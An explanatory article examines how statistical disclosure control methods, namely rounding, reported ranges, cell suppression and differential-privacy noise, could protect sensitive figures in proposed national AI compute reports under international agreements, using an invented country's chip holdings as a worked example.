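# Differential privacy and statistical noise in national compute reports

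## What a national compute report would say and what needs protecting

A compute report is a state's periodic declaration of how much AI computing hardware it holds, given as a national total or broken down by region, site or owner. Such reports exist mostly in proposals so far. Researchers who sketch international agreements on AI often focus on hardware because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can check chips far more easily than algorithms or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims that states might need to check without exposing confidential information. Protecting that information is difficult because an honest report reveals something about a state's strength to its rivals and about its firms to their competitors.

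Statistical agencies have a similar problem. A census bureau collects answers in confidence but must publish tables, and a determined reader can sometimes use a table to work out the answers of one household or company. Disclosure control is any method that changes or withholds figures to prevent this. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-making* (2024) describes the aim as protecting private data "while allowing the computation of useful statistics". Coarsening means publishing less detail, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Cell suppression means leaving chosen entries of a table blank. Noise is a random amount, drawn from a known distribution, that the agency adds to a figure before release. No published proposal for an AI agreement seems to specify any of these methods for compute totals, so using them there would extend established methods to a use that is itself only proposed.

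### What states would declare

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed reporting duties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, and they have drafted a treaty to bring one about. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which they set at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A set of chips that share a site or a fast network counts as a "covered chip cluster" if its total capacity is above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold covers university machines and small firms but very few individuals.

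Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to gather these clusters into declared facilities and give an international technical body a register of them. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and the interconnects that join them. The state would send an updated version at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

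States would have a separate duty to report compute use. They would report any training run above 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) before it began, hand over the training code, and give supervised access to the data. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The two sets of thresholds fit together, since the authors estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

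This draft requires an itemised register but does not mention a published national total. Someone would have to add up the register, and the resulting total would leave out every cluster of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. It would include broken chips, since the draft counts them as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Because everything is converted into H100-equivalents, the total also would not show whether a state owns many old chips or fewer new ones.

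*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold. This working paper for RAND, a policy research organisation, would have companies and cloud providers declare in confidence which large clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" means the power of thousands of high-end chips, though the paper suggests that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical. It considers a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets no number. It leaves negotiators to decide whether an agreement covers only the newest AI chips, older ones too, or even gaming hardware, which would bring in what it calls a "staggering" number of chips.

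The threshold affects disclosure control, though none of these papers discusses it in those terms. A limit of 16 includes many small owners who each barely change the national figure, while a limit in the thousands leaves only a few very large owners, who are hard to anonymise.

Harack and colleagues argue that declaring hardware is useful even though a state could cheat by leaving some out, because checking a concrete claim about a known site is much easier than proving that no secret site exists. They add that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state declares and accounts for, the less is left for hidden activity, although secret chip production would weaken that reasoning.

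### Ownership is less sensitive than use

Baker and colleagues argue that declarations of ownership are less sensitive than declarations of use. A declaration of use would contain a company's algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), and anyone who obtained those would have the product. A declaration of ownership describes data centres, which is less directly useful to a competitor or an adversary. Baker and colleagues concede that an enemy could use a list of data centres as a list of targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. They add that the confidentiality technology they propose for declarations of use could also cover ownership if states wanted it.

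The ranking looks right, but it does not show that ownership figures are safe to publish. The Cold War precedent is also narrower than it first appears, because the superpowers were willing to inform each other rather than the public. Scher and colleagues note in their survey of precedents that the 1991 START I arms treaty dealt with site coordinates and diagrams in a classified agreement.

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. They say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond what compliance requires, and how much rivals can already find out for themselves. The third factor could make some protection pointless, since outsiders can probably estimate large chip stocks to some degree. For a count of hardware, though, the second factor is more useful to a designer. An agreement that caps a state's chip holdings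 needs to establish that they are under the cap. Which firm owns what, where the chips are, and how far below the cap the state sits all go beyond what compliance requires.

### An invented example

Country A, an invented state, makes the problem concrete. It holds 2,000,000 H100-equivalents at ten sites, each with its own operator.

| Region | Sites (H100-equivalents) | Regional total | Share of national total |
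|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600,000 and 100,000 | 700,000 | 35% |
| Centre | 400,000, 300,000 and 100,000 | 800,000 | 40% |
| South | five of 100,000 | 500,000 | 25% |
| Country A | ten sites | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The agreed ceiling is also 2,000,000, so Country A complies but has no room to add more. It files twenty quarterly reports over five years, close to the 90-day interval Scher and colleagues propose. The ceiling is an assumption of this example, because their draft caps training runs and lets its governing council limit annual chip production but does not limit a nation's stock. Country A is a major power, since Harack and colleagues put the world's supply of cutting-edge AI chips at a few million in 2025.

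### A site's figure and the national total

Suppose Country A publishes the regional totals but withholds the site figures. The operator of the small northern site can subtract its own 100,000 from the northern total of 700,000 and learn that its neighbour holds exactly 600,000. An operator in the South doing the same learns only that four others hold 400,000 between them.

The published table therefore reveals one contributor's figure in the North. That contributor might be a firm that does not want competitors to know its capacity, or it might be a military cluster. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive facilities, but their article on the register makes no exception for them, so a military site would be counted in the national total like any other. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that regard chips as part of their strength to resist revealing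 the locations of all their chips.

The national total is a different kind of secret because it doesn't belong to any single site. Harack and colleagues mention in a footnote that a state may be bluffing about its power, and that verification might accidentally expose the bluff. If a government has half as many chips as its rivals believe, publishing the total could reveal this even if the table conceals each individual data centre.

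Methods that protect a site can leave the national total exposed. Suppression is the simplest example. Country A could blank out every regional and site entry, hiding the 600,000 cluster from its neighbour, and still publish the total of 2,000,000.

Noise can fail in the same way, but less visibly. Suppose Country A adds random noise of around 100,000 to its total of 2,000,000, enough to make it doubtful whether the figure includes any one southern site. The noise is only about 5 per cent of the total. It gives the site some protection, but a rival still knows the size of the national stock about as accurately as it needs to.

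Differential privacy can protect each site in a report while giving almost no protection to the national total. It limits how much a released figure can help anyone tell apart two similar sets of underlying data, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets that limit. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* gives the usual condition, which is that adding or removing one record may change the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If each of Country A's ten sites counts as one record and ε = 1, removing one site can make a given published figure at most 2.7 times more or less likely, which is weak evidence for anyone trying to learn about that site. The permitted factors multiply as more sites are removed, so for all ten the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The ICO's *Differential privacy*, from the UK's data protection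 regulator, describes the method as a guarantee about "people's indistinguishability". Its designers had in mind data about many people, each with a small effect on the result. A state that wants to hide its total has to specify that the guarantee covers the total.

The larger the biggest contributor, the harder it is to hide that contributor without also obscuring the national total. In a census, one person is a tiny share of the population, so noise that hides the person barely changes the national count. Country A's biggest site is 30 per cent of its total. Noise large enough to hide whether that site exists would blur the national figure by a similar proportion, which would also protect the total but make the figure much less useful.

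Hiding the total does not protect the sites either. If Country A published only each site's percentage share, the operator of the largest site would still know that its own 600,000 is 30 per cent of the total. It could work out that the total is 2,000,000, then multiply that by each of the other nine shares to get the figure for every other site.

### Who reads the figures

Whether this matters depends on who reads the report. The inspectorate, the body that checks declarations, has the strongest claim to exact figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the low-technology version of its work, in which inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips stay put. A count with noise deliberately added is no use to inspectors checking the racks against a list of serial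 numbers.

Even so, the inspectorate may not need every detail. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks built into the chips might reveal only a general area, and Harack and colleagues think special hardware could let a verifier monitor chips closely without knowing where they are. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) describes "information barriers" that give inspectors just enough information about a warhead to confirm compliance. For Country A, a similar approach would mean confidential access to exact counts under agreed controls, perhaps without the addresses of a few sites.

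Rival governments need to know whether Country A is within its ceiling, and how large an excess could escape notice. No formula settles how much doubt they should tolerate. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the numbers discussed in the nuclear test-ban talks, which ended in a partial treaty, reflected each government's political judgment about residual uncertainty rather than a technical finding. Compute reports would raise the same question, because the noise that stops a rival from learning Country A's true total also stops it from noticing a modest violation. And since Country A is exactly at its ceiling, any upward noise would make an honest report look like a breach.

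In some designs, rival states would inspect each other. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese inspectors present to approve larger training runs, and would let member states help check each other's inventories. Adding noise to a US report would do little to hide the number of chips from China if Chinese officials had already counted them. It would still help protect the figure from other member states and from everyone outside the agreement.

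The public, including journalists, researchers, investors and competing firms, needs much less detail. It needs to know whether the agreement is holding and roughly how fast national stocks are growing. The staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty already varies the detail by reader. The United States and China would exchange annual confidential disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries would volunteer coarser facts, such as how many data centres they have above an agreed size. Public disclosures would be "limited", but Scher and colleagues do not define the term.

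A published figure also reaches everyone else, including rival intelligence services and the operator of the small northern site, who will combine it with what they already know. The operator needs only one subtraction to work out the protected number. Country A therefore has to set its protection against the best-informed reader it wants to keep that number from, even if most of the public would never attempt the calculation.

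## Rounding figures, reporting ranges and withholding cells

For decades before differential privacy existed, statistical agencies blocked subtractions like the northern operator's by rounding figures, reporting ranges or leaving cells blank. Negotiators can follow these methods without a statistician's help, and all three already appear in treaties. But none of them sets a limit on what a reader can learn that holds whatever the reader already knows. A designer has to work out the protection for each table separately, based on some assumption about who will read it.

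### Rounding

The simplest form of rounding moves each figure to the nearest multiple of a chosen base. With a base of 100,000, a true total of 2,040,000 H100-equivalents becomes 2,000,000, and a reader who knows the base can tell that the true total is between 1,950,000 and 2,050,000. Country A's table would not change, because its regional figures are all exact multiples of 100,000, but readers could not know that. The small northern operator would read the 700,000 for North as anything from 650,000 to 750,000. After subtracting its own 100,000, it would estimate its neighbour's capacity at between 550,000 and 650,000, which is within about 8 per cent of the true figure and probably accurate enough to be useful to a competitor.

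Random rounding leaves the direction to chance. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide for US agencies since replaced by an online toolkit, describes the procedure. The agency divides the figure by the rounding base, then rounds up with a probability equal to the remainder divided by the base. With a base of 100,000, a total of 2,040,000 leaves a remainder of 40,000, so the agency publishes 2,100,000 with probability 0.4 and 2,000,000 with probability 0.6. The expected value is 2,040,000, so the method doesn't push totals up or down in the long run. It also doubles the range of possible true totals compared with rounding to the nearest 100,000, because a published 2,000,000 could come from any total above 1,900,000 and below 2,100,000.

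If the ceiling is a multiple of the rounding base, no total at or below it can round to a figure above it. Country A, which sits exactly on its ceiling of 2,000,000, would therefore never appear to breach it. Nearest-value rounding would also hide a real excess of 40,000 in every report. Random rounding with a fresh draw each quarter would almost certainly publish 2,100,000 at least once in twenty reports, since the chance that it never does is 0.6 to the twentieth power, or about 1 in 27,000. But the fresh draws would also let rivals estimate the remainder from the share of reports that round up. After twenty reports, their estimate would be near 40,000, give or take about 11,000.

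Rounding each figure separately can also produce a table that does not add up. If each of Country A's regions held 40,000 less, the true figures would be 660,000, 760,000 and 460,000, and the national total would be 1,880,000. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, the regional figures add up to 2,000,000, but the published total is 1,900,000. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology says of one randomly rounded table that "it looks as if the agency cannot add". Such a discrepancy is embarrassing for a statistical agency, but it could be worse for a state under inspection, because a rival might take it for a false declaration.

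Controlled rounding avoids this by rounding all the figures together. Each figure still moves to a neighbouring multiple of the base, but the rows and columns must add up to the published totals. In the example, North could go down to 600,000 while Centre and South go up to 800,000 and 500,000, for a total of 1,900,000. A solution always exists for a two-dimensional table and usually for a three-dimensional one. Few US agencies were using the method in 2005.

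Readers can learn more from a series of rounded figures than from any one of them. If a state starts with 1,800,000 H100-equivalents and adds 10,000 every quarter, its total rounded to the nearest 100,000 will be 1,800,000 for five quarters, 1,900,000 for the next ten and 2,000,000 for the last five. When the figure first jumps, in the sixth quarter, readers learn that the true total has just reached about 1,850,000. The second jump comes ten quarters later, so they can work out that the state has been adding about 10,000 a quarter. If that pace continues, they can track the true total to within about 10,000, although the rounding was meant to leave it uncertain by 100,000. Random rounding makes it harder to tell when the total crosses a rounding threshold, but the published figure then switches back and forth between two values, and the higher one appears more often as the total grows.

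A declarer can exploit a boundary too. If totals are rounded to the nearest 100,000 and the ceiling is 2,000,000, a state could hold 2,049,000 indefinitely and truthfully publish 2,000,000. The hidden excess would be worth about $1.5 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Rounding every total up would close the gap, because 2,000,000 would stay the same and anything above it would become at least 2,100,000. The published figure would then show little more than which band the state's total falls in.

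### Ranges, and what inspectors learn from them

The Chemical Weapons Convention has states report some chemical production in ranges. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that can also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. The convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* requires a state to declare every site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in the past year, or is expected to in the next. The state gives the amount only as a range: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

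Almost everything else in the declaration is exact. The state names the site and its owner, gives the address, counts the declared plants, describes their main activities and explains what the chemical is for. A government worried about military data centres might prefer to do the opposite and give an exact quantity but a vague address.

American companies take an extra step before choosing a range. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* requires them to add up production at every plant on the site that individually made more than 30 tonnes, then round the sum to the nearest ten tonnes. A company therefore does not have to justify a measurement to the last few tonnes, but the boundaries between ranges become slightly less precise. For example, 196 and 204 tonnes both round to 200, an endpoint that the two lowest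 ranges share.

That edge is a legal threshold. A site becomes open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, if it made more than 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical or expects to. Inspectors therefore need little more than a declaration of 200 to 1,000 tonnes to decide whether they may visit, and the exact tonnage would not change the answer. They can also compare what a site expected to make with what it later declared, and notice when the site moves up a range.

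Readers can often narrow a site's reported range by comparing it with other declarations. OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), a handbook for governments, also requires each state to declare its national production, imports and exports of every Schedule 3 chemical, rounded to three figures. If only one site in the country makes the chemical, the national production figure is also the site's, so a reader who has both declarations knows the site's output to three figures.

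Having two sites is not much safer than having one. Suppose a country declares national production of 1,500 tonnes and has two producers, one in the 30-to-200 range and one in the 1,000-to-10,000 range. Anyone can subtract the smaller site's range from the national total to find that the larger site made between 1,300 and 1,470 tonnes. This narrows the larger site's range from 9,000 tonnes to 170.

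In a compute report, it is useful for one of the ranges to end at the ceiling. If the ceiling were 2,000,000 and Country A declared "more than 1,000,000 and up to 2,000,000", rivals would learn that it complies but not whether it has room to grow. A government bluffing about its strength could continue to do so unless its true holding fell in a lower range than its rivals had assumed.

Bands for individual sites cannot replace the national band. With bands of 50,000 to 200,000, 200,000 to 500,000 and 500,000 to 1,000,000, Country A would have seven sites in the lowest, two in the middle and one in the highest. The lower ends add up to 1,250,000 and the upper ends to 3,400,000, so the site declarations alone do not show whether the country is within its ceiling. Adding a national band does show this, and in this case it does not narrow the band of any single site. The small northern operator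 no longer has an exact regional figure to subtract from.

All this assumes that the state chooses its band honestly. A wide band also makes a false declaration harder to disprove, because even if inspectors find another 100,000 chips, the total may still fall within the band.

### Which cells are unsafe

Rounding and ranges change every figure in a table, including many that put nobody at risk. Cell suppression removes only the unsafe figures and keeps most of the others exact, so an agency needs a test to decide which cells are unsafe. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, describes two such tests. One is the dominance rule, which classes a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributors supply more than k per cent of its total. Agencies have often set n at 1, which catches a region where one company owns nearly everything.

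A rule that withholds a cell only when one contributor exceeds 90 per cent of the total misses regions with two large contributors. In an example from sdcTools, a cell of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. Neither is near 90 per cent, so the rule allows the cell to be published. But the second contributor can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high.

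The p-percent rule starts from that subtraction. Call the cell total X and its two largest contributions x₁ and x₂. The cell is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the total contributed by everyone except the two largest contributors. It is also the second-largest contributor's error if it estimates the largest contribution by subtracting its own from the cell total. The rule requires this error to be at least p per cent of the largest contribution. No other single contributor can make a closer estimate by the same method, so a cell that is safe from the second-largest is safe from the rest. With p = 15, the rule gives the following results for Country A's regions.

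| Region | Two largest sites | Everything else | 15% of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600,000 and 100,000 | 0 | 90,000 | unsafe |
| Centre | 400,000 and 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | safe |
| South | 100,000 and 100,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 | safe |

North would fail at any value of p, because nothing is left after subtracting its two operators' figures. In Centre, the operator with 300,000 can conclude only that the largest site has no more than 500,000, which is 25 per cent too high. sdcTools recommends the p-percent rule over the dominance rule, which tends to protect too much, as Centre illustrates. The matching dominance limit for two contributors is 100 × 100/115, or just under 87 per cent. Centre's two largest sites hold 87.5 per cent of the region's total, so the dominance rule would withhold its figure as well.

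The test has to count owners rather than buildings. Each of Country A's ten sites has a different operator, but if one company ran both of Centre's smaller sites, the region would have only two contributors and would fail the test, as North does. This could happen often, since a few cloud companies own many large data centres.

Agencies sometimes ask firms to waive their protection so that a figure can be published. In North, both operators would have to agree, because the large one could subtract its own 600,000 from the published total and learn the other's figure.

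Both handbooks also tell agencies to keep the value of p secret. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology explains why with an example in which a reader has worked out that a withheld total lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency wanted a margin of 20 per cent on either side, the total must be 100. An agency can keep p to itself, but parties to a treaty would presumably negotiate it, so every rival government would know it.

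### Why one blank is not enough

Withholding only North's figure does not hide it, because readers can subtract the figures for Centre (800,000) and South (500,000) from the national total of 2,000,000 to get 700,000. The report must also withhold a second region's figure, which statisticians call complementary suppression. Software often chooses the smallest remaining figure, which here is South's. Readers would still be able to work out that North and South add up to 1,200,000.

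An agency can check whether the blanks hide enough by using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of equations allows. It enters every published total, adds the condition that no entry can be negative, and calculates the upper and lower limits for each blank. In Country A, North could be anything from 0 to 1,200,000. The p-percent rule also determines how high the upper limit has to be. The second-largest operator must not be able to rule out a size of 690,000 for the largest site, which is 15 per cent above its true size. Adding that operator's own 100,000 gives a required upper limit of at least 790,000 for the region, and the actual limit of 1,200,000 is well above that.

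Withheld cells are harder to protect in tables with both rows and columns. sdcTools gives an example of four withheld cells in a two-by-two block, where the rows must add up to 7 and 3 and the columns to 6 and 4. The first cell cannot exceed 6, its column total. The cell below it cannot exceed 3, its row total, which leaves at least 3 of the column's 6 for the first cell.

Sometimes a reader can narrow the range for a withheld cell to a single value. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives an invented table of four counties by four education levels, in which every row or column with a withheld cell has at least two. Adding two of the rows and subtracting two of the columns still cancels every unknown except one, showing that its value is 1. The pattern that does protect this table withholds nine of its sixteen inner cells.

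The U.S. Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* notes that the bureau sometimes prints a range where it would otherwise withhold a figure. Country A could give North as 500,000 to 1,000,000 and South as 250,000 to 750,000. Because the two must add up to 1,200,000, a reader could narrow North's range to between 500,000 and 950,000, but the upper end would still be above the required 790,000. The public would learn something about both regions, and the neighbour would stay protected by the standard Country A had chosen.

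Country A might instead publish the figures for Centre and South and withhold the national total. It would then need to withhold just one regional figure, and readers would know only that the national stock is at least 1,300,000. But nobody outside the inspectorate could compare the total with the ceiling.

Another technique, controlled tabular adjustment, fills the withheld cells with safe but false values. North would become 790,000 or 610,000, and the other regions' figures would change so that the table still added up. A statistical agency can defend this as a service to its readers, but it seems a poor fit for an arms-control declaration, since a government would be filing figures it knew to be wrong.

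### How readers have undone groupings and blanks

Grouping can fail even when each group looks harmless. Dwork (2026), a pioneer of differential privacy, gives an invented example about breweries in *An American privacy emergency*. The essay, which six colleagues co-signed, attacks a June 2026 US order that makes coarsening the preferred method and forbids adding noise to government statistics.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottler. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To avoid revealing any one firm's employment, the agency publishes totals only for pairs of firms: the two in North Bend, the two in South Bend, the two breweries, the two bottlers, and the two publicly owned firms.

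Those five totals are enough to find all four figures. Adding the brewery total to the public-company total counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves twice the North Bend brewery's figure, and further subtraction gives the other three. If the brewery, public-company and South Bend totals were 50, 45 and 35, the North Bend brewery would have 30 employees.

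Dwork's conclusion that coarsening cannot be fixed is a little strong for this example, because an agency that ran the linear-programming check before release would have seen the problem and could have dropped the public-company total. Outsiders could not then solve the remaining four equations, but any of the four firms could, by starting from its own figure. With so few contributors, a grouping that passes an audit against outsiders may still let insiders work out each other's figures. A compute report that broke down the same few sites by region, by chip generation and by civilian or military owner would run the same risk.

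Readers can also estimate withheld figures from how a series changes over time. *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality* (Holan, Toth and colleagues, 2008) tested this on cells actually withheld from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a US dataset that reports jobs and pay by industry and county. The researchers treated each withheld cell as a missing observation in a series that drifts slowly from quarter to quarter. Their program proposed values on that basis and adjusted them to fit every published total, across industries and across the four quarters of a year. It repeated this 10,000 times, discarded the first half of the runs, and produced an estimate and a margin of error for each cell. The researchers used only public data, and staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics then compared the estimates with the true figures.

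The results varied widely across eleven data sets. In six of them, at least a fifth of the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true value, and in three, every estimate was within 5 per cent. The method did worst on a set in which two of the three series were blank for two whole years, including the annual totals. It had to forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and none of its estimates came within 5 per cent. Each analysis took a few minutes on a 2008 laptop.

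Chip holdings may be easier to guess than wages because chips stay in their racks for years, although a large new cluster would break the pattern. Suppose a third northern site, also of 100,000, operates for Country A's first four reports and then closes. While it is open, North passes the p-percent test and the report shows 800,000. After it closes, North fails and its figure is withheld, but anyone who knows about the closure can subtract 100,000 from the last published figure to estimate the withheld one. Country A would do better to decide before its first report which cells to withhold, and to keep them blank in all twenty.

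Outside information is harder to guard against. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, point out that standard suppression assumes a weak attacker, who can solve linear equations but has no other data. Even so, it withholds about 60 per cent of some 3.6 million figures in the same employment census. They also note that each US state owns its own employment data and can publish it, so a state's release combined with the federal one could reveal what the withheld figures were protecting in another state.

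Many companies could accidentally reveal figures withheld from a compute report. Cloud companies advertise their capacity to customers and investors, and chip exporters may report their sales. If the five southern operators all announced their size, anyone could subtract their combined 500,000 from the 1,200,000 that the two blank regions share and get North's total. The small northern operator would then be as exposed as it was before the cells were withheld.

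### A blank inside a treaty

States have agreed to allow suppression in climate reporting. Countries file greenhouse gas inventories under the UN climate convention in common tables, and they can enter the letter C in place of a figure that would expose confidential information. Expert reviewers may be able to see the withheld figure under separate rules.

Greenhouse gas inventories mark confidential figures with C and use other letters when a figure is absent for another reason. According to the GHG Institute, which trains people to compile inventories, NO means that an activity does not occur in the country, and NE means that emissions exist but nobody has estimated them. A compute report would also need to distinguish a withheld figure from a zero. However, a C beside "military clusters, North" would hide the clusters' size but confirm that they exist, so a government might prefer to merge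 the entry into a broader category.

Confidential entries are hard to reconcile with the rest of the reporting system. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014) contains the rules for industrialised countries' inventories from 2015. Countries should cover all sources and explain their methods clearly enough for others to replicate the results, but nobody can replicate a hidden figure from the public tables. Because inventories should cover all sources, the national total should also include the hidden emissions, so a single C under an exact subtotal is as easy to recover as a single blank in Country A.

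States still seem to want this option. A UNFCCC negotiating draft for the Paris Agreement's tables included a proposal for another code, FX, which some developing countries could use to protect "confidential business and military information". Negotiators on AI hardware will probably face more requests like this than climate negotiators did, because chips would be counted largely because of their military value.

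### Choosing a method when there are few contributors

For a national total with a legal ceiling, the best of these methods is to report a band with its edge at the ceiling. This shows whether the country complies and reveals little else. The main drawbacks are that outsiders cannot follow growth within the band, and that a state at the edge, such as Country A, changes band when it adds one more chip. Both seem acceptable if inspectors hold the exact count.

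Rounding is better suited to showing the public a rough trend. It works best when figures are published rarely, because each release is another chance to see a total cross a rounding boundary, and when no contributor is large compared with the rounding base. Country A's northern table fails the second condition. With a base of 100,000, the small operator can estimate its neighbour's figure to within about 8 per cent, well inside the 15 per cent margin that Country A required under the p-percent rule.

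Suppression makes sense for a detailed table in which most cells combine figures from many owners. Country A has only three regions and would have to withhold two of them to protect one company, leaving Centre as the only regional figure. It might as well drop the regional breakdown and publish only the national band. If rival governments insist on an approximate national total every quarter, a band will not satisfy them, and a rounded series will show when the true total crosses a rounding threshold, so Country A would have to consider adding noise.

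## Adding calibrated noise to a single report

Before Country A adds noise to its national total, it has to decide how large the noise should usually be. Differential privacy provides a formula, but someone first has to choose what the noise should hide. In the examples below, that choice changes the amount of noise by a factor of 600,000.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. It compares two "neighbouring" datasets, x and x′, which usually means that one contains a single extra record. A random procedure M turns a dataset into a published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

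Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Suppose a rival considers two neighbouring datasets equally likely before reading the report. With ε = 1, no published figure can make it more than 73 per cent confident in either. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52 per cent, and with ε = 5 it is over 99 per cent.

The limit on how far the odds can shift holds whatever else the rival knows, a guarantee that rounding and suppression lack. A procedure must be random to satisfy the definition, unless it always publishes the same thing, so bands and ordinary rounding fail. Random rounding also fails. With a base of 100,000, it never rounds a total of 2,000,000 chips to 2,100,000, but it occasionally rounds 2,000,001 to that figure. A reader who sees 2,100,000 can therefore rule out 2,000,000, which no finite ε allows.

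Further calculations that use only the noisy figure do not weaken the privacy guarantee. Country A could round its noisy total to the nearest thousand, or replace a negative figure with zero, as long as it did not use the true total again.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, written Δ, which is the largest difference between the true figures for any two neighbours. The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is

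(1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), with scale b = Δ/ε

This works because the tails fall exponentially. Moving the curve sideways by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε. The standard deviation is √2 × b, or about 1.41 times the scale. In the 2006 version, Dwork and colleagues mistakenly said it equals the scale, so a designer relying on that figure would underestimate the spread of the noise by 29 per cent.

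The Gaussian mechanism uses the more familiar bell curve. Its tails fall faster and faster, so the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit and no finite ε covers every output. The usual remedy is to add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses the common formula for the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With Δ = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 265,000. An exact calculation gives about 211,000, which is still about three times the standard deviation of Laplace noise for the same Δ and ε (71,000). Laplace noise is the better choice for one figure published once, but Gaussian noise becomes more attractive when a state publishes many figures.

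δ is easiest to understand through the worst procedure it allows. If δ were 0.01, Country A could publish its exact total one time in a hundred and a blank the rest of the time, and still satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. Dwork and colleagues reject a similar scheme as a "lottery" that sacrifices a few people each time. They note that δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. For ten sites that means much smaller than 0.1, which gives little guidance. Country A should instead base δ on the chance of complete exposure it could accept, and one in a million seems a more suitable starting point.

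### What the noise should hide

The table gives the Laplace noise that Country A would need at ε = 1, depending on what it wants to hide.

| What the noise hides | Scale | Standard deviation | Share of the total | 95% of draws are within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1.4 | under 0.0001% | 3 |
| The presence of any site up to 600,000 | 600,000 | 849,000 | 42% | 1,797,000 |
| A difference of 50,000 in the national total | 50,000 | 71,000 | 3.5% | 150,000 |

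The noise needed to hide one chip barely changes the total and protects nothing of value. Country A could truthfully describe its report as differentially private with ε = 1 while publishing a total that is nearly always within three chips of the truth. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, the US standards agency, to help people judge such claims. The first thing to check in a compute report is what counts as a neighbour, because ε means little without that definition.

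Noise large enough to hide a whole site would obscure too much. About one report in 56 would show a negative number of chips, and a rival could not confidently tell a state with 1,000,000 chips from one with 2,000,000. Webb and colleagues describe the same dilemma in employment statistics. If the noise hides only one employee, the published figures reveal the size of a company's workforce too precisely, but noise large enough to hide all of Disneyland Resort's roughly 36,000 employees would make the figures for its region meaningless.

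The site-level guarantee also requires a cap on the size counted for any one site, because a sum has finite sensitivity only if there is a limit on how much one record can add to it. Country A could not set the cap at the size of its largest site, because anyone who knew ε and the noise scale, both normally public, could calculate that size. It would have to choose the cap without consulting the data, then count any larger site as if it were at the cap.

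Setting the cap too high adds unnecessary noise, while setting it too low biases the reported total downward. A cautious cap of 1,000,000 raises the standard deviation to 1,414,000, or 71 per cent of the total. A cap of 300,000 reduces it to 424,000, but Country A would then count its two largest sites as 300,000 each, so its total before noise would be 1,600,000. Its reports would understate the national stock by 400,000 on average, and a rival could reasonably call that a false declaration.

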